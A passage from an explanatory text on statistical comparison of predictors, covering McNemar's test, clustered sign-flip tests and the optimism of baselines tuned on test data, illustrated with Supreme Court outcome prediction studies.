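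The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every assignment of labels to cases is equally likely. Court decisions violate this assumption because the reversal rate changes over time. If we shuffled all 28,000 outcomes, reversals would make up about 40% of nearly every term, and the window baseline would almost always guess Affirm and score about 60%. Its real score is 67.5%, so it would appear to have significant skill under this test even though it uses no information about individual cases.

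Shuffling only within each term would avoid this, since every term would keep its own share of reversals and the window baseline would score the same in every shuffle. For votes, we would also have to move all the votes on a case together to preserve the agreement between justices. Shuffling in brain imaging has similar restrictions, and *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a software package for that field, comes with a warning that some permutation methods can be too lenient.

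Even a valid permutation test only tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the features. It can reject that hypothesis for a forest that is less accurate than a simple rule, just as the predictor passed the Pesaran–Timmermann test with 58% accuracy when a constant guess scored 60%.

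## How can two predictors be compared case by case?

When two predictors face the same cases, each case has one of four results. Both can be right, both can be wrong, or only one of them can be right. Suppose a learned predictor scores 73% on 1,000 cases and a baseline scores 70%. The counts might be:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor right | 665 | 65 |
| Learned predictor wrong | 35 | 235 |

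The learned predictor leads by 30 cases, and the whole lead comes from the 100 discordant cases, which only one predictor gets right. The other 900 cases affect both scores equally. If there are only two possible outcomes, the discordant cases are those where the two predictions differ, since one of them must be right.

### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of cases that only the learned predictor gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. If the two are equally accurate in the long run, each of these b + c discordant cases is equally likely to favor either predictor, so b is distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The binomial test against one half is therefore the right test here, although it tells us little about a single predictor when outcomes are unbalanced.

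The number of heads has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example, z is 30/√100 = 3.0, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0027. This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. We used a one-sided version of it earlier, when we treated the 324 disagreements in the caret example as coin tosses.

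The 900 other cases don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the lead. With 100,000 cases in total, a 65–35 split gives the same p-value, but the lead is only 0.03 percentage points.

Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for learning algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, because in his simulations it was the only test for them with an acceptable false positive rate. He points out that the test does not account for variation between training sets or random seeds, so it compares two fitted predictors rather than two learning methods.

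### Exact, normal and mid-p versions

The formula for z uses a normal approximation, but we can also calculate the p-value exactly by adding up coin-toss probabilities. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes, and 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of them have two tails or fewer. A 7–2 split therefore has an exact two-sided p-value of 2 × 46/512 = 0.18.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. Since 36 of the 512 outcomes have exactly two tails, the sum becomes 1 + 9 + 36/2 = 28, and the p-value is 2 × 28/512 = 0.11. The continuity-corrected version of the normal test subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing.

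*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports false positive rates for each version of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The table gives the results for a nominal 5% test and the p-values for three splits. The 16–6 split comes from one of the paper's medical examples, in which 16 cancer patients gained a complete response after a further round of therapy and six lost it.

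| Version | p, 7–2 | p, 16–6 | p, 65–35 | Average false positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.033 | 0.0027 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Normal, corrected | 0.18 | 0.055 | 0.0037 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 0.18 | 0.053 | 0.0035 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.0027 | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The exact test is conservative when there are few discordant cases, because only a few p-values are possible. With eight discordant cases, a 7–1 split has a p-value of 0.070 and an 8–0 split has 0.008, so at the 5% level the test rejects a true null hypothesis only 0.8% of the time. The mid-p version gives 0.039 for a 7–1 split and so rejects the null hypothesis for that split too, which raises the false positive rate with eight discordant cases to 7%. But the number of discordant cases varies from sample to sample, and the rate over all samples never exceeded 5% in the scenarios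 studied.

Fagerland and colleagues advise never reporting the exact or corrected versions. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs, the mid-p version 43, and the normal version 42. The averages in the table understate typical false positive rates, because many scenarios had success rates near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare. The exact test is still reasonable if you need a guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%, which the mid-p version doesn't offer.

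All the versions are in current use. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected test, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses the exact one. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, describes the mid-p version as often preferred for small and moderate samples. The choice of version rarely matters once there are hundreds of discordant cases.

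### The sign test and the paired t-test

McNemar's test is the sign test applied to right-or-wrong scores. A sign test counts the positive and negative differences, drops the ties, and compares the counts with what a fair coin would give. We used one on the accuracy series when we counted eight winning years out of ten. The signed-rank test adds no information beyond the sign test on right-or-wrong scores, because all nonzero differences have the same size and so the same rank.

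We can also run a paired t-test on the 1,000 differences, each of which is +1, 0 or −1. For n cases, the t-statistic is almost exactly:

t = (b − c) / √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n)

The t-test gives 3.01 in the example, and McNemar's test gives a z of 3.00. They differ slightly because the t-test measures variance around the observed lead, while McNemar's test assumes the true lead is zero. The gap is substantial only when the lead is a large share of a small number of cases.

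*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired t-test to several models at once. For right-or-wrong scores, the paper recommends treating this extension as an approximation and checking it with Friedman's test, which ranks the models on each question. Both tests gave a p-value of 0.0005 for six language models on 1,497 questions. With two models, Friedman's test with its usual correction for ties is the same as the normal-approximation version of McNemar's test.

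### The Court study without its raw data

Katz and colleagues didn't report how often the forest and the window baseline were right on the same cases, but their accuracies limit how many cases can be discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two was right. The forest's lead of 2.7 points on 28,080 cases is about 758 cases, so at least about 758 cases are discordant. The number would be that low if the baseline were never right when the forest was wrong. The forest was wrong on 29.8% of cases and the baseline on 32.5%, so at most 62.3% of cases are discordant, which would happen if they were never wrong on the same case.

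| Share of cases that are discordant | Only the forest right | Only the baseline right | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (the minimum) | 758 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 14% (as in the 2015 notebook) | 2,345 | 1,587 | 12.1 |
| 42% (if the predictions were unrelated) | 6,276 | 5,518 | 7.0 |
| 62.3% (the maximum) | 9,126 | 8,368 | 5.7 |

Both predictors choose Reverse for about 30% of cases, so if their predictions were unrelated, they would differ on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. The real figure is probably lower because the forest also uses the Court's past reversal rates. The earlier estimate of 5.4 standard errors came from the published p-value, which implies a slightly smaller lead than the rounded accuracies do.

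If cases were independent, the forest's lead would be significant whatever the overlap, with a two-sided p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸. The bounds don't account for clustering within terms, which would have to multiply the variance by more than eight to bring the lowest z below 1.96. The paired t-test, which gave a t of roughly 4, already allows for that clustering. Katz and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone could replace these bounds with the actual table.

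### Stiglitz's model and always guessing Reverse

Stiglitz also trained a new language model on information from briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. It predicted 82% of cases correctly in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 73% for always guessing Reverse.

We can reconstruct the full table for this comparison. The term had 56 cases, and the model was right on 7 of the 15 affirmances and 39 of the 41 reversals. Always guessing Reverse is right on all the reversals and none of the affirmances. The two therefore disagreed on the nine cases where the model predicted Affirm. The model was right on seven of these discordant cases and the rule on two.

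The exact two-sided p-value for 7–2 is 0.18, and the mid-p value is 0.11. A lead of five cases can't reach the 5% level in the exact test, because even 5–0 has a p-value of 0.0625. The smallest lead that can is 6–0, at 0.031. A test with nine discordant cases has little power, so the 7–2 result doesn't show that the model is no better than the rule.

Stiglitz also reports that the model beat a website that pools human forecasts and was right on 76% of cases. The lead was three or four cases. Even if the model was right on four cases the website got wrong, and the website was right on none the model got wrong, the exact p-value would be 0.125. When Stiglitz retrained the model without oral-argument information, it was right on 40 cases, one fewer than always guessing Reverse.

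The model's lead looks much stronger on votes, which outnumber cases. The model was right on 74% of 501 votes, and always guessing Reverse was right on 65%, which gives the model about 106 wins and 62 losses. If the votes were independent, z would be 3.4 and the p-value 0.0007. But votes on the same case are not independent, and a design effect of 3 would reduce z to 1.96. The earlier ten-case example had a design effect of 3.9, so the lead on votes is not clearly significant either.

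### Keeping cases together by term

To allow for clustering, we can treat each term's net lead as a single observation. The net lead is the number of discordant cases won in the term minus the number lost. Suppose the learned predictor won 40 discordant cases and lost 20 over eight terms of 100 cases each:

| Term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
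| Lost | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Net lead | +5 | +3 | −1 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +6 | +3 |

McNemar's test gives z = 20/√60 = 2.58 and a p-value of 0.010, but it treats the 60 discordant cases as independent. A sign-flip permutation test doesn't need that assumption:

1. Add up the net leads. Here the total is 20.
2. Flip the sign of each term's net lead at random, as if the two predictors had swapped names for that term.
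3. Add up the new values, and repeat for every pattern of signs, or for several thousand random ones.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose total is at least as far from zero as the real one.

With eight terms there are 256 patterns of flips, and 16 of them have a total of 20 or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 16/256 = 0.0625, about six times the one from McNemar's test. Flipping all the cases in a term together preserves whatever they have in common.

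A quick normal approximation to this test divides the total net lead by the square root of the sum of the squared net leads. Here the squares add up to 104, so z = 20/√104 = 1.96. If every case were its own cluster, each net lead would be +1, −1 or 0, so the squares would add up to the number of discordant cases and the formula would be McNemar's.

The sign-flip test assumes that a term's net lead would be equally likely to have either sign if the predictors were equally good. The signed-rank test needs the same symmetry, but it matters less here because the sign-flip test uses the total, not the ranks. It also assumes that terms are independent. If neighbouring terms are related, we can flip whole blocks of them together. Like the signed-rank test, the sign-flip test needs at least six clusters to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

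The cluster bootstrap gives a range for the lead. It draws eight terms at random with replacement, takes all the cases in each, computes the lead in accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters this way. In the example, the lead is 2.5 points with a bootstrap standard error of 0.92 points, so the 95% interval is about 0.7 to 4.3 points. This is too narrow for so few terms, and an ordinary t-interval on the eight net leads runs from 0.2 to 4.8 points.

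*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error of a paired difference, which produces the same 0.92 points without resampling. Miller also found that, for a single language model's score on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

A statistical model can include clusters without using the pairing. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with an effect for each of 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to what an unpaired test gives. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired 1.28. But both effects are the same for every language model, so they cancel when we compare two. The 1.30 therefore doesn't account for one language model's lead varying between subjects, which the sign-flip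 test and the cluster bootstrap both do.

### The size of the lead and the number of cases needed

The 95% confidence interval for a difference in accuracy is approximately:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the 1,000-case example, this gives 3.0 ± 1.95 points, or about 1.0 to 5.0. If we ignored the pairing and combined the two predictors' separate standard errors, we would get −1.0 to 7.0. For Stiglitz's model against always guessing Reverse, the interval is −1.3 to 19.2 points, so the data are compatible with a slight disadvantage or a very large advantage. For the Court study, the interval is 2.3 to 3.1 points if 14% of cases are discordant and 1.8 to 3.6 if the discordant share is at its maximum. Neither of these two intervals accounts for clustering.

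Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. With the correlation, a reader can recover the paired standard error from a more general version of Yeh's formula:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the example, the standard errors are 1.40 and 1.45 points and the correlation is 0.757, so the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point. If Katz and colleagues had published this correlation, we would not need limits on the number of discordant cases.

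The lead needed for significance grows with the square root of the number of discordant cases. These are the smallest splits that are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided exact test:

| Discordant cases | Smallest significant split | Lead | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 8 | 90% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 61–39 | 22 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 532–468 | 64 | 53% |

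A study designed to produce only the smallest significant lead would miss it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead, the number of cases has to be roughly:

n = 7.85 × share of cases that are discordant / lead²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the significance threshold and 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a 3-point lead when 10% of cases are discordant, we need 7.85 × 0.10/0.03², or about 870 cases. The standard formula for two unrelated samples, which evalci uses by default, gives about 3,500 cases per sample. evalci can also run a simulation in which the user sets how closely the two predictors' results are linked.

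If Stiglitz's model really has a 9-point lead over always guessing Reverse and 16% of cases are discordant, detecting the lead would take about 160 cases, or nearly three terms at the present rate of about 60 cases a term. Detecting a lead of 2.7 points, like the forest's over the window baseline, would take about 1,500 cases if 14% were discordant, or about 25 years of decisions.

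## How much does a baseline gain from being tuned on the test data?

A baseline tuned on the test data scores higher there, on average, than it would on new cases from the same source. The excess is the best score among the candidates minus the true accuracy of the candidate that achieved it, and its average is the selection gain. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because it was lucky on these cases, and choosing the top score favors both. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are many poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

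### A constant guess

In the simplest example, a researcher has two baselines, "always Affirm" and "always Reverse", and picks whichever scores higher on the test data. Suppose the test data has four cases, each equally likely to be affirmed or reversed, so both baselines have a true accuracy of 50%. Of the 16 equally likely sequences of outcomes, two are unanimous, eight split 3–1 and six split 2–2. The better baseline scores 100%, 75% and 50% on these respectively, so its average score is 68.75%.

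For larger n, the number of reversals has a standard deviation of √n/2, and its average distance from n/2 is about 0.8 standard deviations. The expected accuracy of the chosen guess is therefore about:

0.5 + 0.4/√n

This gives 54% for 100 cases and 50.4% for 10,000, although the true accuracy is 50% in both.

The gain is much smaller when one candidate is clearly better. If the true rate of Affirm is 60%, the researcher with 100 test cases will almost always choose "always Affirm", and the selection gain falls from 4 points to about 0.5. In the caret example, where 804 of 1,000 cases belonged to one class, the gain is practically zero. The "no information rate" is a tuned baseline, but tuning helps it appreciably only when the classes are nearly balanced or the test set is small.

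### Choosing among K settings

With K candidate settings and n independent cases, the selection gain is at most:

√(ln K / 2n)

To see why, let D be a candidate's score minus its true accuracy, and let λ be any positive number.

1. For right-or-wrong scores on n independent cases, the average of e^(λD) is at most e^(λ²/8n). This is a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma.
2. The largest of K positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so the average of the largest e^(λD) is at most K × e^(λ²/8n).
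3. The exponential curve bends upward, so e raised to the average of λD is at most the average of e^(λD). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the average of the largest D is at most ln K/λ + λ/8n.
4. This holds for every λ, and the limit is lowest at λ = √(8n ln K), where it equals √(ln K / 2n).

For 10 settings and 1,000 cases, λ is 136, both terms in step 3 are 0.017, and the limit is 3.4 points. The limit grows slowly with the number of settings, reaching 4.8 points for 100 settings and 5.9 for 1,000. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the limit.

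The gain can be large if the set of candidates is rich enough. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an odd or even day. Suppose there are 100 students, we observe 50 of them, and we consider all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning "odd" or "even" to the IDs. At least one of these rules will fit all the observed students perfectly, but its predictions for the others will be no better than chance. Its true accuracy is therefore at most about 75%, and the selection gain is at least about 25 points.

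A baseline still gains from the test data if the researcher trains it on separate data but uses the test scores to choose among candidates. Seldin warns that calling data a test set does not make it a proper one. Picking the highest test score introduces an upward bias, even though each candidate's score is unbiased by itself.

### Settings that make nearly the same guesses

The limit is loose when the candidates resemble each other. As in McNemar's test, only the discordant cases can affect which of two settings comes out ahead. For two equally accurate candidates that are discordant on a share d of the cases, the gain is about:

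0.4 × √(d/n)

For "always Affirm" and "always Reverse", d is 1, which gives the earlier formula. With 1,000 cases, the gain is 0.9 points if the two baselines disagree on half the cases and 0.3 points if they disagree on 5%. The general limit for K = 2 is 1.9 points in both situations. Neighbouring windows are usually close to the 5% situation, because the last ten terms and the last eleven nearly always have the same majority. Seldin notes that the richness of the set of candidates matters, and that simply counting them can mislead.

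Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace ln K with information usage, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on noise in the scores. Information usage is at most the entropy of the choice, which is the sum of p × ln(1/p) over the candidates, where p is the probability that a candidate is chosen. The entropy is less than ln K unless all K candidates are equally likely to be chosen.

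For example, suppose one window would win on 90% of redraws of the test data and ten others on 1% each. The entropy is 0.56, compared with ln 11 = 2.40 if all eleven were equally likely to win, so the limit is about half as large. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates of which only one was truly better than the rest, and the bias of the winning score shrank as that candidate's advantage grew.

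### The ten-term window in the Court study

Katz and colleagues don't list every window they tried. The most extreme assumption is that they tried all windows from 1 to 199 terms and kept the best. With 28,009 independent cases, this selection would gain at most √(5.29 / 56,018) = 0.0097, or just under one point, while the forest leads by 2.7 points. The windows' predictions depend on earlier outcomes in the same record, but the limit still applies because each prediction comes before the cases that test it.

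Dependence between cases widens the limit, because luck then comes in larger lumps. In Russo and Zou's version, the limit is s × √(2 ln K), where s is roughly the standard error of a single score. Their result doesn't require independent cases, and a design effect enters by raising s. The limit grows with the square root of the design effect:

| Design effect | Limit if they tried 10 windows | Limit if they tried 199 windows |
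|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent cases) | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 2.4 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

With a design effect of 10, the 28,009 cases are equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones. The limit for 199 windows then exceeds the forest's whole lead. It equals that lead at a design effect of about 7.7. If terms average 140 cases, a design effect of 10 requires a correlation of about 0.065 between cases in the same term, not far above the 0.05 used in the earlier illustration.

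The actual gain is probably far below these limits. Two windows make different predictions only in terms where their majorities differ. Suppose two equally good windows differ in ten terms of 140 cases each. The expected gain from choosing the luckier one is 0.4 × √1,400, or 15 cases, which is 0.05 points. A design effect of 10 raises it to 47 cases, or 0.17 points. The gain would be larger if more windows were close to the best, but some of the 199, such as the very long ones, can't have been.

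M = 10 was also not quite the best value, and Katz and colleagues chose it partly because a "prior decade" is easy to understand. Choosing a nearly best value produces less gain than choosing the best one. If a researcher picks at random among the top ten of 199 windows, the ln 199 in the formula becomes ln(199/10), and the limit for independent cases falls from 0.97 to 0.73 points.

### Luck and knowledge of the future

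The tuned baseline's advantage comes from both selection gain and information about the record that nobody could have had at the start. Suppose windows of 5, 10 and 30 terms have true accuracies of 66%, 67% and 63% over two centuries, and the ten-term window happens to score 67.5%. A forecaster in 1816 with no reason to prefer any window would choose at random and expect 65.3%. The tuned baseline scores 2.2 points more, of which 0.5 come from luck and 1.7 from hindsight about which window suits the Court's history.

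If we could rerun the same history with a fresh draw of cases, the gain from luck would vanish but the 1.7 points would remain. The formulas for selection gain don't limit this second part because it depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Katz and colleagues suggest that tuning helped the baseline in the early decades, which concerns mainly this second part. They don't report how a window chosen only from earlier terms would have scored, so we can't tell how large that part was.

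The right window is hard to know in advance when conditions change. Risk forecasters in finance face the same problem and often settle it by convention, with windows such as 250 or 500 trading days. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, argue that no single window size can do well in all market conditions. Their method chooses a new window at every date:

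1. Fit a forecast to each candidate window of recent data.
2. Check how each forecast performs on every shorter recent window, compared with the best fit to that shorter window.
3. Reject the candidate if it does worse by more than a threshold, which comes from resampling the data.
4. Use the longest window that survives.

The window therefore shrinks after an abrupt change and grows again in stable periods. In simulations with sudden breaks, gradual drift and shifting volatility, this method often had lower forecasting losses than fixed windows, though not in every scenario. The forecasts were of financial losses, not yes-or-no outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to a court whose members change. Even a fixed window chosen with hindsight has the same length for all two centuries, so a rule that adapts can beat it.

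### The best fixed choice in hindsight

Online learning is the study of forecasters who predict one case at a time and find out the answer after each. Researchers usually measure a forecaster by its regret, which Seldin defines as a comparison with the best prediction rule in hindsight from a restricted set. A baseline tuned on the test data is this standard of comparison. If M = 10 was the best window, the forest's regret against the window baselines was about −760 cases, because it got about 760 more right than that baseline.

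We can use regret to ask how much hindsight is worth. A well-known method called Hedge starts with no idea which of K candidates is best:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. For each case, choose a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make its guess.
3. When the answer arrives, multiply the weight of every candidate that was wrong by e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln K / T) and T is the number of cases.

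With two candidates and 100 cases, η is 0.24 and the factor is 0.79. If "always Reverse" has been wrong three times and "always Affirm" has never been wrong, their weights are 0.49 and 1, and the forecaster guesses Reverse with probability 0.33.

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives a guarantee, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, that the expected regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) cases, or √(ln K / (2T)) per case. This matches the limit on selection gain, but it holds for any sequence of outcomes, however dependent. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a closely related method whose average loss approaches that of the best candidate in hindsight.

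Fair coin tosses show why regret resembles selection gain. No method can predict them with more than 50% accuracy on average, but if we see 100 tosses and then choose the better of "always heads" and "always tails", that guess scores about 54% on average. Every forecaster's regret is therefore about 4 tosses on average, all of it selection gain. More generally, *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case regret rate of √(T ln K) for T rounds and K experts.

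For 199 windows and 28,009 cases, the guarantee is an expected gap of at most 272 cases, or just under one percentage point. Someone who gave all the windows equal weight in 1816 and updated the weights after every decision would have had an expected accuracy within one point of the best window's. This guarantee covers the best window's gains from both luck and knowledge of the future. The design effect doesn't widen the gap, because the updates respond to a run of reversals as it happens.

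The formula for η assumes that the forecaster knows T in advance. A version that doesn't need to know T has a guarantee of 385 cases, or 1.4 points. The forecaster must also be able to update after each decision. If it can update only between terms, there are about 200 rounds instead of 28,009, and the guarantee weakens to 11.5 points, which is too loose to be useful.

### The same effect for squared error

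Forecasters of quantities such as growth rates usually measure squared error, and a baseline fitted to the test data has an advantage there too. If we fit k parameters to n cases with noise variance σ², the average squared error on those cases is lower than σ² by about:

kσ²/n

The ten-year example from the t-test section shows this with k = 1. The fitted parameter was the mean lead of 2.1 points, and the average squared distance from it was 48.34/10 = 4.83. The variance estimate, which divides by 9 instead of 10, was 5.37. The difference between the two, 0.54, is the variance estimate divided by 10.

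Fitting the noise also makes the parameters slightly wrong for new data, where the average squared error is higher than σ² by the same amount. The total gap is 2kσ²/n, or 1.07 in the example. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) gives the general version, known as the optimism theorem, which replaces k with the degrees of freedom. For linear regression, this is the number of parameters.

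As the test set grows, a baseline's gain in squared error from being tuned on it shrinks faster than its gain in accuracy. For a 50-50 outcome coded as 0 and 1, forecasting the observed share in the test data instead of 0.5 lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.2475 on average with 100 cases. With 10,000 cases, that gain is a hundred times smaller, while the gain in accuracy from always guessing the more common outcome is only ten times smaller.

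Choosing which parameters to include adds a further bias, which Tibshirani and Rosset call excess optimism. They cite a rough calculation by Leo Breiman that trying every subset of p unrelated variables, none of which has any real effect, adds a bias of about 0.84pσ² summed over all the cases, or 84σ² for 100 variables. If the candidates are nested, so that each adds variables to the one before, Tibshirani and Rosset show that the extra bias is at most 20σ², however many candidates there are. Nested candidates are like neighbouring windows in that each differs only slightly from the next. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in their paper but leaves its main conclusions about choosing subsets intact.

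### Baselines estimated from other data

A baseline estimated from separate training data, by contrast, tends to do worse than the best simple rule. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (Burkart and Király, 2018) tests whether two quantities are related by checking whether a learned predictor that uses one can beat the best constant guess about the other. The best constant is the most common outcome for accuracy, the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Its true value is unknown, so the researcher estimates it from the training data, and Burkart and Király point out that this estimate is uncertain.

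Suppose each case has a 55% chance of being Affirm, so the best constant guess is Affirm, with an expected accuracy of 55%. A baseline that guesses the majority outcome in 25 training cases will guess Reverse 31% of the time, and its accuracy will then be 45%. Its average accuracy over all training sets is 51.9%. If the researcher instead chose the majority outcome in 25 test cases, the baseline's expected score on those cases would be 59.0%. Compared with the best constant guess, the baseline tuned on training data scores about 3 points too low on average, and the one tuned on test data scores about 4 points too high.

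An ordinary paired test treats the estimated baseline as fixed. Burkart and Király call this version potentially liberal, meaning it may reject a true null hypothesis too often. They suggest either increasing the variance in the t-test to allow for the uncertainty in the baseline, or re-estimating the baseline from a different random resample of the training data for each test case. Their software uses the fixed baseline because they consider the exact form of the variance correction an unsolved problem and the resampling is slow.

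The window baseline in the Court study has both problems. It guesses each term's outcome from the previous ten terms, which lowers its score because the estimate can pick the wrong outcome when the Court is evenly divided. Choosing the window length on the test data raises the score, and the published 67.5% is the net result.

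## What do a win and a loss against a tuned baseline show?

Katz and colleagues argue that tuning the window on the whole record "substantially hampers" their efforts to beat the baseline, which makes a win more convincing. A learned predictor that beats the best setting of a simple rule has indeed beaten every setting, but only for the rule, measure and period used in the tuning. A loss to a tuned baseline is harder to interpret because it can have several causes.

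### Beating every setting

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) considered a buyer of upholstery fabric, which is acceptable only if it meets all of several standards, such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger proposed testing each standard separately at the 5% level and accepting the fabric only if it passes every test. The buyer then has at most a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable fabric, however many tests there are.

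The same proof works if we replace the standards with the settings of a baseline:

1. The null hypothesis is that at least one setting is as accurate as the learned predictor, or more accurate.
2. If that is true, pick one such setting. A 5% test against it rejects at most 5% of the time.
3. We reject the overall null hypothesis only if the tests against all the settings reject, including this one.
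4. The overall false positive rate is therefore at most 5%.

The proof doesn't require independent tests, which matters because all the windows predict the same cases. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* calls this approach the intersection-union method. The null hypothesis is a union (the predictor fails to beat window 1, or window 2, and so on), and we reject it only in the intersection, where every test rejects.

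A correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when beating any one window is enough to claim success. A researcher who tests a predictor against ten windows and reports any win has ten chances of a false positive, so the usual Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each test.

The intersection-union method reduces power. If a predictor has an 80% chance of passing each of three tests, it has a 51% chance of passing all three if the tests are independent, and between 40% and 80% otherwise. The method can also be very cautious. A predictor exactly tied with two baselines would pass two independent tests at the 5% level only 0.25% of the time. Berger shows that the false positive rate reaches 5% when a product only just fails one standard and easily meets the others.

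### The top scorer may not be the hardest test

A test against a lower-scoring baseline can give a larger p-value than a test against the highest-scoring one, which is the only test many researchers run. Suppose a learned predictor gets 730 of 1,000 cases right. Baseline A gets 700 right, with 65 cases that only the predictor gets right and 35 that only A gets right. Baseline B gets 698 right, and the corresponding counts are 216 and 184. McNemar's test gives z = 30/√100 = 3.0 against A and z = 32/√400 = 1.6 against B, so the one-sided p-values are 0.001 and 0.055. The predictor leads B by more cases, but it also disagrees with B more often, so chance could more easily explain the lead.

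We should therefore test every setting and report the largest p-value, which here is 0.055. This makes little difference when the settings produce similar predictions.

We can put a limit on the problem for case outcomes in the Court study. If the forest and the M = 10 baseline were never wrong on the same case, z would be 5.7, the lowest value in the earlier table. For a window that scores lower, the lead grows faster than the possible number of discordant cases, so z can only be higher. M = 10 was not quite the best window, but even against one that scored 68%, z would be at least 4.7. These figures assume independent cases, and clustering within terms would reduce them, possibly by more for some windows than for others. Katz and colleagues report term-level tests only for M = 10.

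### When a tuned baseline is still too easy

**The simple rule may be weak at every setting.** Suppose half of all cases come from lower courts that the Supreme Court reverses 75% of the time, and half from courts that it reverses 45% of the time. Every window baseline guesses Reverse and scores 60%. A learned predictor that scores 63% beats them, but a rule that guesses each lower court's most common outcome would score 65%. Katz and colleagues cite research showing that the lower court strongly predicted reversal in some periods, but they gave only the forest, not the baseline, information about which court each case came from. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a simpler rule could have used that information as well as the forest did.

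**The tuning may have used a different measure.** Katz and colleagues tuned the window for case accuracy but used the same one for justices' votes. Another window may suit votes better, so the p-values for votes don't cover the whole family of windows. Another window would need to gain about four points to erase the forest's lead on votes, which seems unlikely but is easy to check with the published code. The measures differ even for cases, because they describe the window as the best for accuracy over all cases, while the paired t-test weights every term equally.

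**The tuning and the test may cover different periods.** Katz and colleagues say that the forest beat the tuned baseline by nearly 5% over the last century, but they tuned the window on two centuries. The invented accuracies below, with the same number of cases in each century, show how this mismatch can exaggerate a lead.

| | First century | Second century | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window baseline, M = 10 | 70% | 62% | 66% |
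| Window baseline, M = 4 | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Learned predictor | 69% | 67% | 68% |

Over both centuries, M = 10 is the better window, and the learned predictor beats it by 2 points. In the second century, the predictor beats M = 10 by 5 points but beats the best window for that century by only 1 point.

We don't know whether this happened at the Court, because Katz and colleagues don't report the best window for the last century. They also don't say whether "nearly 5%" refers to cases or votes. If it refers to cases, and both centuries had the same number of cases, a 2.7-point lead overall would mean a lead of only about 0.4 points in the first century. The last century leaves out the early decades, when the forest did worst against the baseline.

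### Why a loss is ambiguous

A learned predictor can lose to a tuned baseline because its information is useless, because it had too little data to use the information well, or because tuning raised the baseline's score. Suppose cases come in equal numbers from eight lower courts. The learned predictor guesses each court's most common outcome in the training data, and the baseline always guesses Affirm. In the "no signal" scenario, 55% of cases from each court end in Affirm. In the "real signal" scenario, the rate is 40% for one court and 55% for the other seven.

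| | Learned predictor | Always Affirm |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, 25 training cases per court | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| Real signal, 25 training cases per court | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Real signal, 250 training cases per court | 55.1% | 53.1% |

In the second row, knowing the true rates would gain 2.5 points, but the learned predictor loses because it guesses wrongly for some of the other seven courts. It wins with ten times as much training data. The losses in the first two rows look alike, although the signal in the second row is real.

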